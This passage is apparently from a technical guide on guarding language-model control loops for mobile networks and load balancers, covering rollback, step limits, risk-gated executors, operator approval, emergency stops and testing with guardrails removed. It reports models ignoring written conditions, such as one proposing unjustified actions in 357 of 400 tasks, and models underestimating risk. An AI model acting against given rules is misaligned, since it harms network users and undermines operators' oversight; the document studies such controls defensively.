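Bad data also changes which fallback is best. If contradictory measurements caused the invalid replies, a conventional controller would use the same measurements and might move the setting the wrong way without reporting an error. The program should check the measurements before handing control to the conventional controller, and use the scheduled value if they fail the check.

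The draft requires the software to reject and log any number outside its permitted range, never to clamp it. The software may then tell the model why and ask for an alternative. But a loop that rejected every slightly excessive proposal would often make no change when one was needed.

### When a valid change does harm

Rollback means returning a setting to an earlier value because a change made things worse. Under the draft, the software must record the current state before every change, and may not make the change if the recording fails. After the change, it must measure again. If the condition hasn't improved, the software must restore the recorded state automatically and inform a human.

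The program should roll back a change if a cell is above its limit and the change moved load in the wrong direction or by far more than predicted. This is better than undoing every change without a visible improvement, which would undo some good ones, such as the 0.5 dB increase at 18:00 on the football evening. That change relieved A slightly even though the crowd pushed A's load up. If B goes above 100%, though, the program should relieve it at once and look for the cause later.

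The program has to wait at least the dead time before it judges a change. If it checks after one minute when the effect takes four minutes to show, every change looks useless, and the program reverses each one before it can work. A reversal also takes four minutes to show, so the program should accept no new proposals for that setting during that time. Otherwise the model may respond to an overload that is already easing.

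The recorded setting is not always the right one to restore. On the football evening, the program raised the offset from 2.5 to 4 dB at 18:02 and to 4.5 dB at 18:03. Undoing the first change by restoring 2.5 dB would also cancel the second, which may have been harmless. A cooldown avoids this because each change then has its own result before the next one starts. The recorded value may also be out of date, like the 6 dB left over from the night, in which case the scheduled value is better. If another agent has changed the setting since, restoring the old value would overwrite that agent's change.

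**The step limit.** Suppose a setting is 4 dB away from safety, the step limit is 1 dB, and a cycle lasts five minutes. If each decibel moves 6 points of load and B is at 112%, a return that obeys the step limit goes like this:

| Time after the alarm | Distance from safety | B's load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 4 dB | 112% |
| 5 min | 3 dB | 106% |
| 10 min | 2 dB | 100% |
| 15 min | 1 dB | 94% |
| 20 min | 0 dB | 88% |

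B stays above 90% until the last step, 20 minutes after the alarm, even if the phones respond immediately. A single step of 4 dB would bring B below 90% at once but would also add 24 points to A's load. The large step is clearly better if A is at 60%, because A then rises to 84%. If A is at 75%, it rises to 99% and is overloaded instead of B. In that case the two loads add up to 187%, so no offset can keep both cells below 90%, and the operator has to turn away new sessions.

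The guardrail should therefore let a return to safety exceed the step limit, but only as far as the receiving cell has room. If the designer can't check how much room there is, the return has to obey the limit, and the whole design has to account for the 20 minutes. An operator who can accept only 10 minutes of overload has to keep the setting within 2 dB of the safe value or shorten the cycle.

### What a rollback cannot restore

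Rollback restores a setting but not the calls that dropped while the setting was wrong, and it can cause more calls to drop. Suppose a bad offset moves 200 phones on calls from cell A to cell B, and one handover in a hundred fails. About two calls drop on the way to B, and about two more drop when the rollback sends the phones back to A. Rollback also can't recover sessions that an overloaded cell refused, and a restarted base station needs time before it can serve phones again.

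Smith and Pai allow an action that software can't roll back only when the fault is of the highest severity, and by default only once a day for the same target. But some actions are only partly reversible. A sleeping cell can be woken, but waking it doesn't undo the effect on the people whose calls it was carrying. The classification of an action as reversible should therefore consider its effect on users as well as whether the setting can be restored.

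### When a guardrail keeps firing

When a limit triggers once, the event only needs to be logged, because the limit worked as intended. Repeated triggers mean that the model keeps proposing settings the limits don't allow, and the right fallback depends on the pattern of these violations.

The threshold for suspending the model has to be higher than the number of times the step limit fires during a legitimate large move. The 5 dB move for the football crowd takes four cycles at up to 1.5 dB each, and the limit cuts the proposal in the first three. A program that suspended the model after three firings would stop it before it finished the move. Five firings in a row would be a better threshold here.

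If the step limit keeps cutting proposals in the same direction and the loads don't respond, the measurements may be stuck or the commands may not be reaching the network. Returning to the scheduled value is then safer than switching to a conventional controller, which would make the same mistake with the same measurements. If the proposals alternate between up and down, holding the current setting stops the swing immediately but may leave the setting at an extreme. An offset that swings between −1 and 5 dB is better set to its average over a full swing, 2 dB. If the absolute limit fires in every cycle, the setting has reached the end of its range. Holding it, switching to a conventional controller or returning to the scheduled value won't solve the underlying problem, so an engineer has to find another remedy.

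A program that can suspend the model also needs a rule for when to reinstate it. Without one, the program could suspend and reinstate the model every few minutes, which would itself be an oscillation. In the draft, the software calls a human after three failed attempts by default, and after five at most. It may not try the same remedy again until a human permits it or the fault clears and later returns.

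The draft also limits the number of changes, by default to five an hour in total and three a day for any one target. An operator may raise the daily limit to at most five. The football crowd alone would use up four changes, so these limits suit occasional repairs, not a loop that tunes a setting continuously.

### Releasing changes in stages according to risk

Since a rollback can't restore everything, it makes sense to check risky changes more thoroughly beforehand. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) puts these checks in an executor, a program between the AI planner and the network. The planner can only submit requests, for example to put a cell to sleep. The executor releases each request, rejects it, or holds it until there is more evidence.

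The executor first rejects requests that are malformed, have expired, or rest on old data. The maximum age is 30 s for energy saving and 10 s for protecting a slice. It also rejects any reversible action that lacks a valid rollback handle, which is a reference to a working procedure for undoing it. Liu and colleagues note that a valid handle doesn't prove that the network can physically recover. The executor then calculates its own risk score between 0 and 1:

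> risk = 0.3 × type of action + 0.3 × age of the data + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × load

The type of action counts as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Age is a fraction of the permitted maximum, conflict measures overlap with other active requests, and load is the average use of the resources concerned. For energy saving, the score leads to one of three results:

| Risk score | What the executor does |
|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | releases the request, if a separate statistical estimate of the risk is also low enough |
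| between 0.30 and 0.80 | obtains further evidence |
| 0.80 or more | rejects the request |

A request to put a cell with 20% load to sleep is a medium-risk action (0.5). If there are no conflicts and the data is 15 s old, the score is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.34, so the executor requests evidence. If the data is only 6 s old, the score is 0.25, and the executor can release the request immediately. The weights and thresholds are hand-set defaults.

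The evidence comes from separate checking programs, such as one that tests whether the neighbouring cells have room. If all of them approve, the request can go ahead. A single veto stops it, and an undecided result goes to a human. Some requests need this evidence whatever their score, including those where the planner's risk estimate differs from the executor's by more than 0.15. This helps catch cases where a language model underestimates the danger of its own proposal.

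The network may change while evidence is being gathered, so just before release the executor compares the version number of the affected settings with the number at approval. If another program has changed those settings since then, the approval is void.

Liu and colleagues tested the last stage on an emulated 5G radio network, with scripted requests in place of a language model. One test covered exclusive leases, which briefly reserve a setting for one program. Without a guard to enforce the leases, programs sent commands during another program's lease in 66 of 72 test windows. With the guard, which blocked all 259 attempts, this happened in none. However, the completion rate for requests not meant to conflict fell by about 8 percentage points. Part of this drop came from a flaw in the guard, which didn't check who held a lease and so refused 368 requests from leaseholders.

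Another test compared two responses to a refused command. A controller had to deliver data to a phone by a deadline, while another program kept changing the same setting, which invalidated the controller's commands. When the controller waited for its next regular decision, 77.3% of 405 transfers arrived on time. When it immediately reread the setting, recalculated and resent the command, 89.9% did, and the number of commands to the base station rose by only about 6%. A control loop needs a planned response to refusals because a refusal protects the network without solving the original problem.

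Repeating a refused request unchanged doesn't work. In a simulation, the executor gave a reason with each refusal, and scripted planners that used it to correct the request succeeded within three retries whenever the request could be corrected. Planners that sent the same request again were still failing after 24 attempts. The executor evaluated requests that could never succeed at most twice. In half of these cases, the planner's new versions made no progress, so the executor called a human. The rest ended in a final rejection. The scripted planners always interpreted the reasons correctly, which a language model might not do.

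The full staged executor wasn't clearly better than simpler designs. In a simulation of energy saving, it scored 3.15, while a rule that refuses an action when the load is above a threshold scored 3.86. Both took unsafe actions in 0.97% of decision periods. In the same comparison, an executor that acts first and rolls back if the result is bad exceeded the 5% cap on unsafe actions at every setting, because an unsafe action counts even if the executor reverses it later. That result supports checking before acting, but the check can be as simple as a load threshold.

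The executor took about 3 ms to decide when it requested no evidence and about 1.8 s when it requested some, which happened in roughly four out of five cases. Both times are short enough for a loop that runs once a minute.

### Asking a person first

The Net Analyzer goes further and makes every configuration change wait for an operator. Its developers tested it with a robot dog that walked back and forth between two indoor 5G cells while sending live video. They deliberately set the handover parameters badly so that the robot's connection kept switching between the cells.

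GPT-4.1-mini detected the repeated handovers and requested the logs, which showed that signal differences of less than 1 dB were triggering them. It then read the configuration and identified the settings as too sensitive. When the operator asked for better values, it recommended raising both the offset and the hysteresis (an extra margin against switching back) from 2 to 4 dB, and the waiting time from 100 to 320 ms. The operator approved, and ordinary software wrote the new values to both cells. The video's frame rate was much steadier than in a run without the system.

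The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but it doesn't test whether approval catches mistakes, because the operator never received a bad recommendation. The initial settings were also deliberately bad, so almost any correction would have improved them.

An operator can approve one set of values while the program applies another, and the paper contains a possible example. The recommended values in its published dialogue are an offset of 4 dB, a hysteresis of 4 dB and a waiting time of 320 ms, but a screenshot of an applied change lists 6, 4 and 3, without units. The two may come from different runs. The 3GPP standard encodes offset and hysteresis in half-decibels, so the applied values would be 3 dB and 2 dB, which don't match the recommendation either. Approval is only useful if it covers the exact values that the program writes, so the approval screen should show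 them in plain units, and code should then compare them with the values read back from the network.

Approval also takes time. While the operator decides, the program holds the old setting, with the risks that holding carries. An approval that comes 20 minutes later may no longer suit the traffic, so it should expire in the same way as a late reply from the model. A one-minute loop makes 1,440 decisions a day, which is too many for a person to approve one by one, but a person can approve the limits, the goal and any unusual changes.

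### What operators keep for themselves

Deutsche Telekom made a similar distinction in late 2026. According to Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, the company wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes. Less critical ones already go ahead without it. Geelen writes in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the company's RAN Guardian agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at German Christmas markets in the month after its launch in November 2025. During Carnival, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company doesn't say how many of these actions it had to reverse, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether approval is still necessary.

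In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, a vice president for software engineering at Orange, describes giving AI control gradually. The AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries, and only later coordinates work across the whole network. Operators have to earn trust at each step. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) also suggests starting with supervised operation and reserving approval for high-risk steps. It finds that existing frameworks give too little detail on how engineers should receive alarms and override a running agent.

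Both NGMN and the draft require a way to stop the AI altogether. Smith and Pai insist that a human must be able to withdraw the software's authority at any time, with immediate effect and without having to confirm. They also want a separate pause function that stops changes but keeps the monitoring running. NGMN adds that an emergency stop must trigger an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs.

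The two requirements are compatible if the program treats stopping the model and resetting the offset as separate steps. When an engineer presses the button at 05:00, the program should ignore the model from then on. But if it also exits at once, B's offset stays at 6 dB and the cell overloads three hours later. So unless the engineer takes over the setting by hand, the program or a watchdog must return the offset to its scheduled value or start the conventional controller before it shuts down.

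## Testing a guarded loop

Engineers can prove that a clamp works, but they have to test the whole loop to see how well it runs the network. The most informative published test is the HAProxy benchmark by Chauhan and Pendyala, because its logs contain both the changes the model proposed and the changes the program made. HAProxy is a load balancer, a program that spreads web requests over a group of servers.

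### The HAProxy benchmark

The benchmark used 15 open-weight models with 350 million to 35 billion parameters. Each model controlled groups of 3, 5, 7 and 9 servers for 10 minutes at a time and made a decision every 10 seconds. About a third of the servers returned an error on 5% of requests throughout the run, and the rest returned no errors. The prompt contained each server's error rate, weight and number of connections, along with the model's recent actions. The model could set a server's weight between 1 and 100, remove the server from service, put it back or do nothing.

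In each cycle, ordinary code allowed at most three actions, at most one removal, and a weight change of at most 50. It dropped surplus actions and reduced larger weight changes to the limit. Chauhan and Pendyala completed 224 runs with a model in control and 16 with no intervention, half of those with the faults switched off.

Some models use only part of their parameters, called active parameters, for each word they generate. Models with more than roughly 3 billion active parameters reduced the errors users received by a median of about 88%. Smaller ones were unreliable, and the smallest never removed a server. The next table covers all the models. Where it gives a range, the two values come from the two methods HAProxy used to distribute requests.

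| Servers | Faulty servers | Median reduction in errors | Median time until every faulty server had been removed once | Cycles in which a guardrail fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 90–93% | 59–79 s | 0.56% |
| 5 | 2 | 84–85% | 152–178 s | 1.79% |
| 7 | 2 | 86–90% | 170–171 s | 1.82% |
| 9 | 3 | 77% | 240–289 s | 2.38% |

Chauhan and Pendyala compared the models only with doing nothing, so the 88% is the benefit of having some controller, not of using a language model. Healthy servers never returned an error in this benchmark, so a rule that removes any server with errors would have found the faulty ones almost immediately.

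The improvement also came with higher latency. With the larger models, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 40 ms, compared with 16 ms when nothing intervened, and the slowest 1% took at least 49 ms, compared with 18 ms. Removing a third of the servers gives each remaining one 50% more requests. The model didn't receive latency figures, and no guardrail covered latency. Average latency also rose during the runs, from about 12 ms to between 17 and 19 ms, so it might have risen further in a test longer than 10 minutes.

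Long reasoning made the models too slow. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, they generated about ten times as much text per decision, but the reduction in errors stayed at 86%. The typical cycle lengthened from 10 to 12 seconds, and runs completed about 50 of their 60 decisions. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 20B needed 18 seconds per cycle and reduced errors by 74%, compared with 88.5% at low effort.

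The prompt's advice to restore a server after several cycles without errors may have caused many of the reversals that occurred in 80.4% of runs. A removed server receives no requests, so its reported error rate drops to zero whether or not the fault is still there. A model that followed the advice would put the faulty server back, measure errors again and remove it again. The decision history couldn't prevent this, since the published example lists past actions and their times but not their results.

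Chauhan and Pendyala didn't test other prompts, so the 80.4% doesn't measure how much of the oscillation the models caused. A better design would leave a suspect server in service with a weight of 1. In the runs without intervention, each server handled about 244 requests a second. If a faulty server in a group of three had a weight of 1 and the other two had weights of 100, it would receive about 3.6 requests a second and return an error every 5 or 6 seconds. Those errors would be enough to show that the fault persists, but far fewer than the 12 a second the server returns at full weight.

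### Whether the guardrails prevented disasters

Chauhan and Pendyala call the guardrails a "deterministic safety floor". They argue that without the cap on removals, some models would have removed several servers at once, and that this kind of overreaction caused the worst results. But every run had the guardrails on, including the one with the worst result. In that run, Qwen3.5 2B controlled three servers, and errors were 667% more frequent than when nothing was done.

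With one faulty server in three, doing nothing gives an error rate of 1.7%, and an increase of 667% brings it to nearly 13%. The faulty server fails on only 5% of requests, so even sending it all the traffic would produce an error rate of 5%. The other errors must have had a different cause. The most likely explanation is that the model removed all three servers for part of the run, since HAProxy returns an error when it has no server to use. Another possibility is that overloaded servers timed out.

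The cap of one removal per cycle still lets a model remove every server over successive cycles, and it can empty a group of nine in 90 seconds. The cap was never triggered in the runs with three servers, because no model proposed two removals in the same cycle. Chauhan and Pendyala report no absolute limit on the total number of servers removed. A rule that keeps at least two of three servers in service would have held the error rate to 5% at most, unless the remaining servers were overloaded. With nine servers, a minimum of six would still let the model remove all three faulty ones.

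In the larger groups, the cap on removals fired in 62 cycles, but it may have blocked good decisions more often than bad ones. When two or three servers are faulty, removing them together is correct. The cap fired mostly on the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and three of the four Qwen3 models never removed a healthy server in any run. For those three, the cap probably only delayed the right action by a cycle or two.

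The weight limit fired in 120 cycles, mostly with small Qwen3.5 models, but it is loose enough that a weight can go from 100 to 50 and then to 1 in two cycles. Removing a server bypasses the limit and takes the server's traffic to zero in one cycle.

A published example of one cycle shows an error that no guardrail would stop. Three servers had error rates of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 per second. The model halved the first server's weight and reduced the third's from 100 to 75, but left the second's at 100 and described that server as healthy. It therefore moved traffic from a server with 0.3 errors per second to one with 0.8. Both weight changes were within the limit.

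The guardrails didn't prevent the worst outcome in the benchmark, but they may still have helped, since the benchmark doesn't show what would have happened without them. Repeating all 224 runs with one guardrail off would test that guardrail's effect and take only about 37 hours.

### Why a low firing rate proves little

Over the whole benchmark, the guardrails fired in 1.63% of cycles. This low rate is not evidence that the model is safe or that the limits are working.

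One reason is that the prompt and the limits can overlap. The prompt advised halving a failing server's weight, which changes it by at most 50. The limit allows changes of up to 50, so a model that follows the prompt never triggers it. How often the limit triggers then mostly measures how well the model follows instructions.

Dangerous proposals may also be too rare to appear in a short test. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) tested a system that repairs faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. They passed 78 recorded model proposals to the code that checks them. The code allowed 77 and rejected one, which asked for three extra copies of a program when the limit was one. It also stopped all the deliberately bad inputs in a separate set, which is better evidence that the checks work.

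If a test produces no dangerous proposals, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on their rate, with 95% confidence. Even 78 proposals with no dangerous ones would be compatible with a rate of 3.8%, or 55 dangerous proposals a day in a loop that runs once a minute. To show that they occur less than once a week, an engineer needs about 30,000 cycles without one, or three weeks of operation. The real requirement is higher because successive cycles resemble each other.

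A high firing rate doesn't prove that a guardrail is useful either, as the Qwen3 removals show. The rate is worth logging separately for each guardrail, but at least four other measures are needed too.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it can reveal when no guardrail fires |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Number of times per day that the setting changes direction | Oscillation within the limits |
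| Time at a limit | Share of cycles in which the setting is at its minimum or maximum | A range that is too narrow, or slow drift to one end |
| Worst KPI | Worst five-minute average of every KPI, including those the loop doesn't control | Overload, or harm to another service |
| Recovery time | Time from a disturbance until all KPIs are acceptable and stay so for 10 minutes | A loop that reacts too slowly |

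The offset that swung between −1 and 5 dB because of dead time never triggered a guardrail, but it would reverse direction about 200 times a day. If the prompt states the maximum, the model may stop proposing anything higher, so the guardrail's firing rate is zero while the offset stays at 6 dB all afternoon.

In the HAProxy benchmark, a quarter of the runs never removed every faulty server. These runs have no recovery time, so the medians in the table cover only the successful runs. A fairer summary would also give the share of runs that failed.

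### Removing one guardrail at a time

An engineer has to run the same test with and without a guardrail to find out what it contributes. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a set of data checks. Its benchmark contains 600 wireless tasks in which measurements may be old, missing, contradictory or in the wrong unit. The language model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposes an action, and the program decides whether to apply it, wait, request the data again or call a human. A monitor checks the data for faults, a governor uses the monitor's findings to choose among these options, and a repair step fixes faults such as a wrong unit.

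| Version | Unsafe actions applied, share of all tasks | Justified actions applied safely |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 7.8% | 72.5% |
| Without unit and field-name conversion | 15.7% | 72.5% |
| Without repair | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Without checks for old or contradictory data | 35.5% | 72.5% |
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| Without the governor | 69.3% | 72.5% |

The second column of figures matters as much as the first, because a program could avoid every unsafe action by blocking everything. Removing repair is the clearest example, since it made the system both less safe and much less useful.

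The effects of removing each part separately can't simply be added together. Removing the monitor raises the unsafe share by 61 points, and removing the governor raises it by about as much. Each is useless without the other, because the governor has nothing to act on if the monitor finds no faults. When limits overlap, removing one may appear to make no difference. For example, if cell B's offset is near its maximum, the absolute limit stops a large increase even when the step limit is off. An engineer should therefore also test removing guardrails in combination. Three guardrails give eight combinations, from all on to all off.

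The scoring needs checking as well. Lu and colleagues later found that their scoring program had marked 39 correct decisions as unsafe. It had counted 47 of the complete system's tasks as unsafe, or 7.8%. Without the 39 errors, the count falls to 8, or 1.3%.

These tests cover data checks and single decisions, not step limits in a running loop. The closest experiment with a clamp is the simulation by Xia and colleagues, in which clamped commands often failed to protect the guaranteed data rate. They also ran it without the clamp, with scripted programs instead of language models proposing the commands. Unclamped commands broke a physical limit in 85 to 99% of cycles. But they missed the guaranteed rate in only 30 to 86% of cycles, compared with 65 to 92% with the clamp.

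The comparison in which the clamp seems to have made service worse is probably unfair. Unclamped commands can allocate more power or spectrum than the cell has, and a simulator may calculate data rates as if the cell could supply it. In an over-the-air test, Xia and colleagues counted only the cycles whose commands were physically possible. At the highest error level, the guaranteed rate then failed in 9.4% of cycles with clamping and 24.7% without. A simulator for removal tests has to handle an impossible command as the equipment would, for example by refusing it or cutting it to the rated maximum.

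A guardrail can also affect what the model proposes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone controller trained together with a layer of code that corrects unsafe commands. A simulated test flight with that layer switched off showed that the controller had learned to fly well with the corrections, but not to obey the safety limit without them. A language model may likewise propose different changes if its prompt states the limits or its history contains clamped values. This calls for two tests, one that turns off only the code and one that also deletes the limits from the prompt.

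The alternatives to the history window are no history, past actions without results, and the full record. The HAProxy benchmark used only one form of history, so it can't show whether history reduced or increased the reversals.

All versions should face the same simulated traffic, and each should run several times because a language model's answers vary. Chauhan and Pendyala used a single random seed, so their results don't show how much a repeat would differ. For the two-cell loop, running each of the eight combinations ten times in five scenarios (a normal day and four hard cases) takes 400 runs. If each run covers two hours of network time, it needs 120 decisions, which take about 4 minutes at 2 seconds each, so all 400 runs take about 27 hours.

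A guardrail may be worth keeping even if removing it changes nothing in the hard cases, because it can limit errors that the tests didn't include. The removal test is more useful for finding guardrails that do harm, such as a step limit that keeps the loop from relieving an overload.

### Reading the code before running it

Some faults are easier to find by reading than by testing. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used language models only before deployment, to write short Python programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity. A simulator scored each program, and the models revised the best ones. None of the 144 programs written without this feedback beat a fixed division of capacity, but the search with feedback found one that did. The finished program has 98 lines and runs without a language model.

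One group of users in their test had a target of 80 Mbit/s. When the radio signal faded badly, that target was out of reach even with 90% of the capacity, so the best response was to release the capacity to everyone else. The program decides this from a running average of signal quality, on a scale from 1 to 15:

> new average = 0.3 × latest reading + 0.7 × old average

The program releases the capacity when the average is below 6.5 and at least two of the last three readings are below 6. If the signal drops from 15 to 5, the average after *k* low readings is 5 + 10 × 0.7ᵏ. That is 6.7 after five readings and 6.2 after six, so the program should release the capacity on the sixth low reading. It did so when Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari ran it on a prepared sequence of readings.

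Reading the code also exposed a bug in a second program, written with a different model. A line at the end of every cycle overwrote the variable that recorded the decision to release, so the program could never act on it. The simulator's score had shown that the program did poorly, but not why. Results on real 5G equipment were consistent with the diagnosis. During the fade, the faulty program kept an average of 86.6% of the capacity for users whose target was out of reach. This left 38.6 Mbit/s for other users, compared with 228.6 Mbit/s under the working program. Each program ran only once in each condition, for about two minutes, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

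The working program also had a weakness. Its source code shows that it calculates how much capacity the 80 Mbit/s target needs from signal quality alone and never checks the measured data rate. In a simulation where each unit of capacity carried 10% less data than the program assumed, the share of missed targets rose from 2.4% to 79.9%. The program had been allocating just enough capacity, so a small shortfall made it miss the target most of the time. Changing one line to assume 10% less capacity cut the misses to 2.2%, but the other users lost 6.3 Mbit/s. This fix relied on knowing the size of the error, which the program would have to work out from the measured data rate on a live network.

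Nobody can read a language model's decision rules in this way, but an engineer can read the code around it. A cooldown timer that restarts every cycle, for example, is the same type of bug as the overwritten variable, and it would block every change after the first. The engineer should also predict the output for a fixed list of proposals, then run them through the code in order. With a starting offset of 5 dB, a step limit of 1.5 dB, a maximum of 6 dB and no cooldown, proposals of +4 dB, "NaN", −40 dB and an empty reply should give offsets of 6, 6, 4.5 and 4.5 dB.

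### From recorded data to a live trial

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends introducing a learned controller in stages, starting with recorded data, then moving to simulation, then using its output only as advice, and finally running a limited live trial. The same order suits a language model. Each stage can miss faults that the next one finds.

In a replay test, the program sends the model measurements recorded on past days and passes its answers through the guardrails. This is an easy way to find unreadable replies, wrong units and slow responses. The test needs many calls because slow replies are rare. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), which covers computing tasks for self-driving cars, gives a 95th-percentile reply time of 4.3 seconds from only 27 calls, so the figure depends on the slowest one or two.

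Replay can't test stability, because the recorded loads don't respond to the model's changes. If cell A stayed crowded for an hour on the recorded day, the model will keep raising B's offset for an hour, even if its first changes would have relieved the crowding on a live network. The guardrails can therefore fire more or less often in replay than they would in live use.

The removal tests and the hard cases belong in simulation, where the loads respond to the model's changes. The simulator has to include the dead time and how the strength of the offset's effect differs between day and night. Engineers can check the simulator by feeding in past changes and comparing the predicted loads with the recorded ones.

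In an advice-only test, which engineers call shadow mode, the model receives live measurements, but the existing controller keeps control and the program only logs what the model would have done. This exposes the model to real faults in the data without risk to users. Three weeks of testing provide the 30,000 cycles calculated above.

Its weakness is that errors don't accumulate. Suppose the existing controller holds the offset at 2 dB and the model proposes +1.5 dB every minute. The log shows a series of modest proposals, each to raise the offset to 3.5 dB. If the model had been in control, it would have reached the 6 dB maximum in three minutes. The history window must also list the existing controller's changes as the ones applied, or the model will treat its own proposals as commands that failed.

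**Limited live trial.** The model now controls one pair of cells within a narrow range, such as −2 to 2 dB, which keeps B's load at or below 82% at noon. The operator can compare the model with the existing controller by choosing at random which one runs each day for several weeks. Before the trial, the operator should decide what will end it, such as any cell's load staying above 90% for five minutes after the model makes a change.

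The trial should include deliberately induced model failures and tests of rollback, which is the least tested part of such systems. The 2026 survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found 13 working systems, none of which had been tested through the full chain of proposal, checking, execution and rollback. The survey suggests running 20 harmful and 20 harmless changes, then counting how many harmful changes the program reverses and how many harmless ones it reverses by mistake. If it reverses 18 of the 20 harmful changes, the measured rate is 90%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 70 to 97%.

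Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system makes every change wait for approval, which is also a useful restriction for the first live days. In their experiments, a script approved every plan that passed the checks, so they didn't test whether a human would have caught a bad one.

### Hard cases

The HAProxy benchmark had one fault, which was present throughout. A network control loop also has to handle changing conditions and incorrect data, and normal days may contain few examples of either.

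A bad result in a hard case reveals a flaw in a controller only if another controller could have done better. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched automatically for conditions in which a controller does much worse than the best conventional method does there. For each of three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, they found cases in which it lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance. The load-balancing controller, for example, sent small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. A search for the lowest score alone would mostly have found network failures that no controller could handle. Likewise, if cells A and B are both at 95%, no offset can help, so the conventional controller should be run on every hard case too, for comparison.

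**Delayed data.** In the two-cell loop, a change normally takes four minutes to show in the data. The simulator can add another three minutes without warning, which makes a four-minute cooldown too short. The program should notice the old timestamps and make no changes until current data arrives. Giving a model this rule in writing isn't enough, because it may not follow it. Lu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the conditions for applying an action, but it still proposed applying one in 357 of the 400 tasks in which the data didn't justify it. The checking code stopped all 357. A harder version of the test gives old data a current timestamp, so the program can detect the delay only by noticing that changes take too long to have an effect.

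The **frozen sensor** test should freeze the readings at plausible values, such as 85% for A and 60% for B, because a simple range check would catch a zero. If the offset starts at 0 dB at noon and the model raises it by 1.5 dB a minute, it reaches 6 dB in four minutes and B's true load rises to 106%. Real loads vary slightly from minute to minute, so the program can treat several identical readings in a row as missing data. A second version of the test freezes only A's reading, which is harder to notice because B's still changes.

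**Sudden demand.** The football crowd adds 30 points of load to cell A within 4 minutes. The test should continue after the crowd leaves, since a loop that copes with the surge may be slow to return the offset afterwards. Another run should start with cell B at 80% load, so that no offset can keep both cells below 90%. The loop should then share the overload between the cells and alert an engineer, rather than move the offset back and forth.

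**A model update.** A new version of the model is a new controller, even if the prompt and the limits stay the same. In the HAProxy benchmark, Qwen3.5 2B and 4B, two models from the same family, had the same prompt and guardrails. Of the servers that the 2B model removed, 29% were healthy, while the 4B model removed every faulty server and no healthy ones. The engineer can keep a set of 500 recorded requests, including some from the hard cases, and send them to both the old and new versions. The old version should answer the set twice to show how much its answers normally vary. If the provider of a hosted model may change it without notice, the engineer can run a smaller set every day. If the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other, the loop should go back to giving only advice until the new version has passed the simulation tests.
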